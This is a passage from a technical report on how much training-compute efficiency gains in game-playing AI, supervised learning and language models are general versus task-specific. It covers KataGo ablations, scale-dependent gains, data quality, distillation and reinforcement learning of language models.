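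| Predicting ownership and score | specific to Go | 190 | 1.65 |
| Hand-made inputs and shortcuts | specific to Go | 161 | 1.55 |

The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of the 50-fold saving. The general techniques contribute 3.6 and the Go-specific ones 2.6, which leaves a factor of 5.5 that no ablation explains. If the factors do multiply, the saving, measured in doublings, is 32% general, 24% specific to Go and 44% unexplained.

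Even the measured gain is hard to classify. Wu argues that predicting ownership illustrates a general rule: when a result is the sum of smaller outcomes, a network should learn to predict those too. Counting ownership prediction as a general method raises the general share of the measured gain from 58% to 80%.

Wu suspects that the product is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. This would close the whole gap only if the average factor rose from 1.45 to 1.92 over the rest of the 19 days, which seems like a large increase. Wu also mentions differences in infrastructure and implementation. Some differences in the training recipe also went untested. ELF used 1,600 search steps per move, while KataGo averaged 225 at first and 400 later. KataGo also began with a small network that needed about 1/24 as much computation per position, and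 switched to its full-sized network only after a week.

The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Wu estimates that KataGo was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, another replication of AlphaZero that also started with small networks. The six factors would explain almost all of that gain. This close match may be a coincidence, however, because Leela Zero's compute use is very uncertain and it learned partly from data that ELF's networks generated.

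### The same techniques in Connect Four and chess

In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) added three of KataGo's techniques to Go-Exploit and tested them in Connect Four. Go-Exploit is their variant of AlphaZero that begins many practice games from stored positions instead of the opening. Varying the search effort and forcing exploration with pruning each helped it learn faster. Occasionally branching a game to try a different move made little difference.

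These results show that two of the techniques carry over, but they don't give a value for *g*. Trudeau and Bowling measured the average win rate over 600 learning steps, and each step covered a fixed number of new positions instead of a fixed amount of compute. If their version discarded the quickly searched positions, as KataGo does, each step required extra search.

Go-Exploit's results also differed between games. After 300 learning steps, its four versions scored 48% to 58% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 75% to 80% in 9×9 Go. By the end of training, the ranges were much closer, at 59% to 64% in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in Go. How well a technique seems to transfer can therefore depend on when researchers stop the comparison.

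*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) applied more of KataGo's methods to chess. Training took 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs and cost $43. The program reached a rating of about 3,250 on a scale based on Stockfish 13 when it used 100,000 search steps per move.

| KataGo technique | Factor in Go | Result in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Varying search effort | 1.37 | dropped |
| Forced exploration and pruning | 1.25 | kept, no separate measurement |
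| Global pooling | 1.60 | kept, seemed to speed up learning but not to raise final strength |
| Predicting the next move choice | 1.30 | kept, no long comparison |
| Starting with a small network | not measured | kept, worked repeatedly |

Varying the search effort makes sense in Go because games are long and each result takes a lot of computation. Chess games are shorter, and Braun's network was already learning to predict results without the extra games. The quick searches used 43% of the planned search effort, but their positions did not serve as main training examples. They also finished early, which left too few games running to keep the GPUs busy.

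This explanation is reasonable, but Braun's experiment was not a clean test of the technique. Braun's quick searches were a quarter as deep as the full ones, while KataGo's were initially a sixth as deep and took only 33% of the effort. Different settings might have worked better. If the technique gives no benefit in chess and the other three work as well as they do in Go, the general factor falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

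KataGo's ownership target has no obvious counterpart in chess, where the result isn't a sum over squares. Braun's network instead learns to predict the remaining length of the game, and it receives hand-made chess inputs, such as which pieces are giving check. Braun also considered tuning the chess program's settings on small Go boards, where experiments take less compute, but decided the results were unlikely to carry over.

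### Stockfish's neural evaluation

The neural evaluation that Stockfish adopted in 2020 combines a general method with a design that suits only certain games. The general method is to learn an evaluation from examples instead of weighting features by hand. The design, known as NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a network with only four layers, whose inputs encode where the pieces stand in relation to the kings. A typical move changes few of these inputs, so the engine can update its last calculation instead of starting again. The network was still about twice as slow as the old evaluation, but its greater accuracy more than made up for the lost speed.

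NNUE has spread to related games. Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, uses a version adapted to other board sizes and pieces. But NNUE's speed depends on reusing calculations across long series of nearly identical positions. An image classifier usually receives unrelated photographs, so it would gain nothing from this reuse.

Stockfish's tests compared the complete neural evaluation with the old one, so we can't tell how much of the roughly 90 Elo gain came from learning and how much from chess-specific design. Both have continued to matter. By August 2023, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the neural one, according to project documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*.

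Meanwhile, the developers kept adding chess knowledge to the network's inputs. For Stockfish 18, they added inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other. This took over half a year and gained about 14 Elo on one type of processor, according to their notes, copied in the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025). By Erdil and colleagues' conversion, this is a multiplier of only 1.1. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Switching to a learned evaluation thus moved some of the game-specific design into the choice of inputs.

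### Methods that spread from images and language

Residual connections and batch normalisation, two methods from image classification, have spread much more widely than NNUE. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance across a batch of examples. KataGo uses both in every residual block, and Braun's chess network also uses both. Transformers have residual connections too, but they usually normalise each example separately, so batch normalisation has spread less widely than residual connections.

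This is good evidence that both methods are general, but it doesn't measure how much they save in each field. Wu left them in place in every ablation. To calculate *g*, someone would have to remove them from an image classifier and from a Go program and compare the factors.

The transformer moved from language to chess with some changes. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by the Leela Chess Zero team, reports that its first transformer played about as well without search as the team's best convolutional network, using less than half the computation per position. Later changes helped the network learn which squares matter to each other, since a rook can attack from across the board. One of these changes made the network play as well as one 50% larger, while slowing it by only 10%. But two techniques that had succeeded in other fields, mixture-of-experts layers and gated linear units,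 brought no noticeable gain.

Monroe (2024) reports in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that a network of this kind clearly outperforms AlphaZero's with an eighth of the computation. The saving comes from combining a general architecture with a chess-specific adaptation, and it doesn't hold in every system. When Braun tried a similar adaptation in a much smaller program, the program predicted moves slightly better but processed only about a third as many positions per second as it did with a convolutional network, and Braun kept the convolutional design.

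### Tuning to a benchmark in supervised learning

Many improvements in supervised learning don't carry over to other tasks either. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, with images from sources such as satellites and wildlife cameras. On several tasks, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. In some cases, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helped where newer architectures did not.

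Fang and colleagues compared accuracy, not the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, so their result doesn't show that the 44-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet is specific to ImageNet. A network could need less compute to train on satellite images without being more accurate. But their result weakens the assumption that progress on one set of photographs carries over to all others.

The problem is clearer in language models. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer with the same code and training recipe. Most did not improve performance. The paper suggests that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors tried them.

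*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer changes and larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes had statistically significant effects after correction for multiple comparisons. With one of those two, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. A change can therefore fail to carry over even when the task stays the same and only the model's size changes.

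### Which field has the larger general share

Supervised learning looks more general if we count the methods that have stayed in use. Several of KataGo's ideas came from supervised learning. Global pooling resembles a design that had already improved image classifiers, and earlier Go programs had used supervised learning to predict replies and ownership. But varying the search effort and pruning the policy target make sense only for a program that searches during self-play. Global pooling and reply prediction are the only two of Wu's general techniques that an image classifier could use in some form, and they account for a factor of 2.1 in KataGo's measured ninefold gain.

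But looking only at lasting methods makes progress in supervised learning seem more general than it is. People have forgotten the dozens of changes that, unlike residual connections, helped in only one paper. KataGo's ablations include techniques that are useless outside Go, whereas a list of famous image classification methods leaves out the ones that failed to generalize. Applying a Go technique to chess is also a harder test than applying an ImageNet classifier to satellite photographs, which it can process with almost no changes.

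The closest supervised-learning equivalent of *g* comes from the NanoGPT contest, where a three- to fourfold saving on the small model became a 2.5-fold saving on the larger one, giving a *g* of roughly 0.66 to 0.83. But carrying savings over to a larger model is a much easier test than moving from Go to chess, because both models learned to predict the same kind of text. The general share may well be larger in supervised learning, but none of these studies measured it in a way that can be fairly compared with games.

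## Compute scale and data as sources of measured efficiency

The NanoGPT techniques saved slightly less on a larger model than on a small one. The transformer's advantage over older designs, by contrast, grows with training compute. Some of the apparently steady progress in language models may therefore come from the transformer, introduced in 2017, and ever larger training runs. Better training text may explain much of the rest.

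### How one change can look like steady progress

A scale-dependent improvement is a change in method whose compute multiplier varies with the amount of compute used. Suppose a laboratory switches to a method whose loss falls more steeply as compute grows, and after that changes only its budget, which it raises tenfold each year. The old method then needs an ever larger multiple of the new one's compute, as in this made-up example:

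| Year | Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 |
| 1 | 10²¹ | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| 2 | 10²² | 8 × 10²² | 8 |
| 3 | 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16 |

An analyst who compared each year's model with the old method would conclude that efficiency doubles every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch. At a fixed 10²⁰ FLOP, the multiplier would still be 2.

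The earlier formula for the multiplier, rewritten in terms of the new method's budget *C*, becomes the following when both loss curves have the same floor:

$$M(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/k_{\text{old}}} C^{\,k_{\text{new}}/k_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

In the example, the new exponent is 1.3 times the old one, and 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2. The 2024 fit for language models assumes a constant multiplier, so the growing advantage would appear in it as an effect of time.

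### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern by training small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

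Most later changes to the transformer made little difference. In ablations on a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of encoding word positions improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function by 1.17, while efficiency differed by less than 5% between learning-rate schedules. The separate ablation factors multiply to 3.43, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with four older components restored. The older version's exponent was 0.089, so these changes hardly affected the slope.

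The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Using Chinchilla's loss equation, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two rules are almost equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that at 2 × 10²³ FLOP the older rule needs nearly ten times as much compute to reach the same loss.

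Extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, taken as the 2025 frontier, all the improvements together multiply efficiency by 21,400 over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10, which together account for 91% of the doublings. For 2012 to 2023, the multiplier is 6,930, or 2.23 per year, so efficiency doubled about every ten months. The statistical fit gave a doubling time not far from this, 8.4 months.

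The share could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2, based on earlier papers, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of these designs grows with compute. The studies differ widely on its size. One estimates 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20 times at only 10²⁰.

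The measured gain also depends on the baseline, as in Christiano's proposed chess matches. Gundlach and colleagues project that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would gain about 63% a year over LSTMs. If the mixture-of-experts advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2 as the models grow, the same series would show no further gain over ordinary transformers after the first year.

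### Extrapolating across five orders of magnitude

The small experiments measured multipliers of 6.3 and 26. Larger estimates assume that the curves stay straight beyond the tested range. In a survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues drew conclusions about 10²³ FLOP from experiments that went up to only 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The degree of scale dependence might change at larger scales.

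The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is ten orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM in the experiments used. Nobody knows whether an LSTM would keep improving over that range or level off.

The LSTMs may also be less well tuned, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is more than the gap between LSTMs and transformers at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Another overlooked setting could change the result as much.

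Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the two exponents by varying that difference by 25% either way while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, around a central value of 3,360, about half their main figure. Spread over 11 years, that range is 1.75 to 2.6 times a year. As long as the curves don't bend, the yearly rate is much less sensitive to the difference in exponents than the total is.

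### Progress at a fixed scale

If a developer had trained every model with 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Forethought calculates doubling times of 13 months for the smaller gain and 7 months for the larger by spreading them over 2017 to 2025. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the 155-fold gain is about 1.6 times a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

A follow-up based on the NanoGPT contest also found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. It held the text, target loss and approximate model size constant and estimated the number of operations behind each record. The total gain since the contest's 2024 baseline was roughly 30-fold, which the follow-up spreads over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 because the baseline replicates GPT-2's design. The record has since fallen further. The time of 39.9 seconds, reached just before the hint table brought in far more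 text, would put the rate at about 1.8-fold a year, although some of the newer savings came from lower-precision arithmetic.

The agreement between the two estimates is partly a coincidence. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs, while the contest began with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the small experiments imply a total gain of about 2.9-fold and the contest's average rate implies 6.8-fold. The contest may include tricks that work only at its scale, or the experiments may have left out some useful changes.

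At a fixed scale, then, language-model methods seem to have improved more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Dorner's Atari rates use fixed scores, so growing compute budgets can't inflate them. The rough 12-month doubling time for Atari, measured in training compute, is therefore easier to compare with the 18-month figure for language models than with the 8.4-month figure.

### The case for data

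In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data is the main source of improvement and that researchers overlook it. Qwen3, a Chinese language model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to more text and to synthetic text, written by other AI models, that targets the mathematics, code and exam questions people use to test models. Developers also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

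These examples make the idea plausible but don't measure it. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and training on more data takes more compute. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence and proposes testing the idea directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han ran such a test for *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest collection came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Since loss isn't comparable across different texts, they scored the models on ten fairly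 easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

Patel and Han found that, over six years, better data alone gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 (1.51 times a year) and better recipes alone gave 3.7 (1.24 times a year). Changing both at once gave a multiplier of only about 15 (1.57 times a year), whereas independent gains would multiply to 44. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but the gains overlap a lot when measured in compute. After the data improved, the newer recipe added a factor of only about 1.25. Averaging over both orders of making the two changes, as Shapley values do, gives data about 72% of the gain, counted in doublings.

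This is the best evidence that data matters more than methods, but it applies to small models and easy benchmarks. The choice of dataset for each year also affects the result. The Pile, a collection that mixes web text with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than the 2019 collection, probably because training on ordinary web prose helped more on the benchmarks. Patel and Han note that many improvements to model design mainly made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

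### Whether data gains last at larger scales

The advantage of filtering data can shrink as compute grows, whereas the transformer's advantage grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it after many passes over the data. At 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered sample showed no sign of catching up with those trained on most of the filtered versions.

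A small model seems to waste capacity on bad text, while a large one can learn something from it. When Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order, a 330-million-parameter model usually improved if trained for long enough. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal with image-text pairs. Keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best at the smallest budget, but the loosest filter worked best at a budget 20 times larger. A small set of good examples becomes less useful when it is repeated many times.

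This reversal may be far off for real systems, however. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using a 240-trillion-token collection unfiltered might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. Forethought puts today's largest runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10,000 times smaller. Good filtering can therefore save compute for some time, though perhaps by less than the factor of 12 found in the small models. In a larger comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though the developers of one new dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

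Some of the saving credited to data comes from using text better. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion tokens, including many repeats. Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 model reached the same score on a common-sense benchmark with fewer than 10 billion tokens. The NanoGPT follow-up estimates that including this tenfold saving would raise its estimated rate of progress from 1.6 to about 2.2 times a year. Much of the saving may come from training on each document only once. If so, OpenAI could have achieved it in 2019 by collecting more text of the same quality.

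### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a 2018 language model, with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a roughly 30-fold reduction in compute, but only for a developer who already has BERT. Training both models takes 3% more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation can therefore explain fast catch-up progress without reducing the compute needed to build the first model with a new ability.

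*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) argues that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model at a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Byrnes guesses that changes to the core algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the hardware and 8 for better data. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total. But Patel and Han later measured factors of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes, which are reasonably close to his guesses.

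Ho thinks both data and scale dependence matter but isn't sure that either explanation fits the evidence. Models kept improving in the year before his survey without much growth in training compute, which favours the data explanation. Yet some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

The two explanations may partly apply to different measurements. Scale dependence better explains the 8.4-month estimate, since exam-style training data probably does little to reduce loss on Wikipedia. Data probably explains more of the faster rates measured on benchmarks.

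### Data that an agent makes for itself

In games, the closest equivalents of better data are exploring more usefully, choosing which past experience to replay, and using search to produce better moves to learn from. Nobody can repeat Patel and Han's test exactly with a learning agent, because a better network also generates better data, and giving a new agent an old agent's data would remove part of the new agent's advantage.

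KataGo's ablations allow a rough comparison with language models. Two changes to how the program generated games, varying the search effort and forcing exploration, together cut training compute by a factor of 1.7. The additional training targets cut it by a factor of 2.1, and changes to the network and its inputs, including two small shortcuts for finishing games, cut it by a factor of 2.5. If the savings are counted in doublings, data generation accounts for 24% of the measured gain, or 59% if the targets also count as data. Both shares are below the 72% for language models, but they exclude the large part of KataGo's total saving that the ablations didn't account for.

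Learning from recorded experience is closer to supervised learning, and better data can also make a larger network worthwhile there. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (2023) expanded recorded robot data with artificial examples from a generative model. With the expanded data, a network with about six times as many parameters scored 11.7% higher on walking and running tasks, but the larger network was no better with the original data. The benefit appeared with only one of the three algorithms tested with larger networks.

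### Whether an algorithm's advantage grows with scale

The clearest evidence that performance in reinforcement learning depends on scale comes from simulated robot control. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) compared SAC, a widely used algorithm, with a new one, BRO, at several network sizes. Adding parameters to a plain network eventually made the agent worse, but adding them to networks designed to keep training stable improved it, with diminishing gains as in supervised learning. BRO beat SAC at every size and with every type of network. Its best score was over 90% of the maximum, while SAC's best was about 25%.

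No SAC network in the comparison reached BRO's level, so the results don't give a finite multiplier. They also don't show that BRO's advantage keeps growing with network size, since BRO scored about the same with 5 million parameters as with 26 million. Stable network designs may act more like fixes that make larger networks usable, which is also how Patel and Han describe many changes to language models.

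Other studies show that network size can affect which algorithm looks best. *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that SAC tolerated changes in network size, while MPO and AWR depended on particular sizes. *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that collecting experience in parallel improved results at every size. This looks more like a general gain than one that grows with network size, though the study measured scores, not compute multipliers.

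*Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) comes closest to directly comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning. It trained reinforcement learners on the same recorded data as a supervised baseline that mainly imitates the recorded actions. The best amount of data grew with compute at about the same rate for both, with an exponent of about 0.27. This exponent describes how to divide a budget and doesn't measure how much performance improves. For agents that collect and reuse their own experience, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) needed an equation of a different form from the one usually used for supervised learning.

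More compute can produce a record without a new algorithm. Zheng and colleagues scored 54.0% on Craftax with A2C, an algorithm from 2016, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. They used 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion and chose the network size with a scaling law. The best network size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.43, so a team that kept its network small would waste more compute as its budget grew. This resembles the mistake Chinchilla corrected in language modelling. Standard networks for robot control have also often been small, with only two small layers.

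Zheng and colleagues tested only A2C and left comparing how different algorithms scale to future work. Outside chess, where Stockfish's multiplier rose from 6 to perhaps 16 with longer games, no game study described here measures how one algorithm's compute multiplier over another changes across a wide range of budgets. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning of language models is also scale-dependent, but offers no measured curve. Scale dependence is therefore a well-supported cause of measured progress in language modelling but only a plausible one in reinforcement learning.

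## Efficiency gains in reinforcement learning of language models

In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had improved with reinforcement learning after pre-training. Other developers soon did the same. The earlier comparisons treated supervised and reinforcement learning separately, but here reinforcement learning improves a model produced by supervised learning. Researchers have measured how performance grows with compute during reinforcement learning and how much compute some training recipes save, but not how fast the methods improve from year to year.

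### Learning from checked answers

The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests. It writes several attempts, each a long chain of reasoning followed by an answer, and the program scores the answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the weight of attempt *i* is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

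$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

As in self-play, a language model trained with reinforcement learning produces its own training data and is scored only at the end of each attempt. But AlphaZero started from random moves, while a language model starts with most of the knowledge it needs and trains on thousands of different problems instead of one game.

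Language models trained with reinforcement learning also have no opponent. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as a single action, so nothing changes the situation partway through the response. A program that plays against itself always has an equally strong opponent, which keeps its chance of winning near one half. But mathematics problems don't get harder as the model improves, so trainers have to adjust the difficulty themselves, for example by dropping problems the model nearly always solves.

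Grading is also less reliable than in Go, where the rules determine the winner. An answer checker can reward a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, or reject one in the wrong format.

### Ord's arithmetic

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a language model very little information for the compute it uses. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. An untrained model could learn at most about 16 bits from each one, since that is how many it takes to pick a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pre-training, because a well-trained model can already predict most tokens fairly well.

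In reinforcement learning, a whole attempt yields one success or failure, which is at most one bit of information. Early reasoning models wrote over 10,000 tokens per attempt, and Ord guesses that tasks at the limit of later models' abilities take about a million tokens.

| Training | Tokens per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, for most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
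| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Dividing the second row by each of the last two rows gives 30,000 and 3 million. Ord summarises the loss as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Even one bit per attempt is a maximum, which the model gets only when it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries

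$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

The figure of 3 bits for pre-training is also too high. Gundlach and colleagues put the lowest possible language-model loss at 1.9 nats, or 2.7 bits, per token. If a trained model's loss is about 3 bits, then about nine-tenths of that loss comes from text that no model can learn to predict. The two figures come from different models and text, so this correction is rough, but it would reduce the ratio for reasoning problems from 30,000 to about 3,000.

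### Why so few bits can be enough

Ord concedes that these are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it learns, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment usually isn't. Partial credit could also give more than one bit per attempt.

In his reply to Ord, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge says he agreed with the reasoning at first but found it hard to reconcile with results. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and sometimes ten updates bring a clear gain. His central argument is that pre-training supplies many bits about predicting text, most of them irrelevant to the task, whereas every bit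 of reward is about succeeding at it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that *k* graded attempts at a problem carry at most *k* bits, but that the reward separates the signal cleanly from the noise.

Millidge's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than rewarding those attempts. Imitation provides far more information per token from similar data, so the amount of information can't be what matters most. He still accepts that rewards are too sparse for a model to learn a language from scratch, which is why reinforcement learning needs a strong starting model.

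Reinforcement learning often adds few new approaches to those a model already uses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. With 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.2 to 2.7, and 87% of the later solutions used an approach already present in the earlier sample. The model had mostly become more likely to choose approaches it already knew. On one planning task where it had rarely succeeded, however, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

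Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning by arguing that it teaches narrow skills well but gives up the breadth of pre-training. The results of Cheng and colleagues support only part of this. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved mathematics in both models they tested, while scores on other subjects often rose in one and fell in the other. But when they trained the same models to imitate worked solutions, which provides a signal at every token, the models forgot more than they had under reinforcement learning. The narrow set of training problems seems to explain the narrow gains better than the lack of information in the training signal.

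### What more compute buys

Ord's second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, compares measured gains from reinforcement learning with those from more computation at answering time. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much computation at answering time raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

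Ord estimates that it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much pre-training. Citing Epoch AI and Jones's experiments with Hex, he assumes that 100 times the training compute is worth 1,000 times the compute at answering time. But Jones measured a factor of about 15 for every tenfold increase in training, which gives 225 instead of 1,000. Ord's method squares this number, so the millionfold increase would shrink to about 50,000-fold.

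A reader of the online version, *How well does RL scale*, pointed out that the arithmetic about bits can't by itself explain the poor scaling. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve would shift to the right but stay just as steep. The curve becomes flatter only if efficiency falls during training. Ord agreed, and suggested that longer attempts could be partly responsible. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the updates.

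Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis and that the slopes are based on a few points. It also argues that OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was still a small part of its training budget, and that methods have probably improved since.

Neither of Ord's papers measures algorithmic progress, and an inefficient method can leave more room for improvement than an efficient one.

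### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the most extensive public experiments, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, kept 1,000 of the problems aside for testing, and fitted the share of attempts that succeeded with

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

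Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted its course up to 100,000 and put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law of the kind used for pre-training, fitted to the same data, wrongly predicted 100%.

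That run made about 7,400 updates, each using roughly 2,000 attempts. The rewards could therefore have carried at most 15 million bits, or less than two megabytes, to a model with 8 billion parameters.

The table gives some of the fitted values for ScaleRL, the recipe the team assembled from existing techniques.

| Version | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness *B* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
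| Longer attempts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

All three changes raised the ceiling by more than the team's margin of error of two percentage points. Repeated runs of the standard version differed by up to 1.5 points. Longer attempts and larger batches also slowed early progress, so a comparison on a small compute budget would have wrongly favored the standard version.

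The evidence on other changes is less consistent. In short tests on a simpler recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. This reduced small rounding differences between the GPUs that generate attempts and the GPUs that train on them, which had been distorting the updates. A newer loss function also raised the ceiling considerably. But when Khatri and colleagues removed these components one at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling changed by no more than the margin of error. The components may partly solve the same problem, as in the ablations of game programs. The ceilings from the early tests are also less certain because they come from runs of only about 4,000 GPU-hours.

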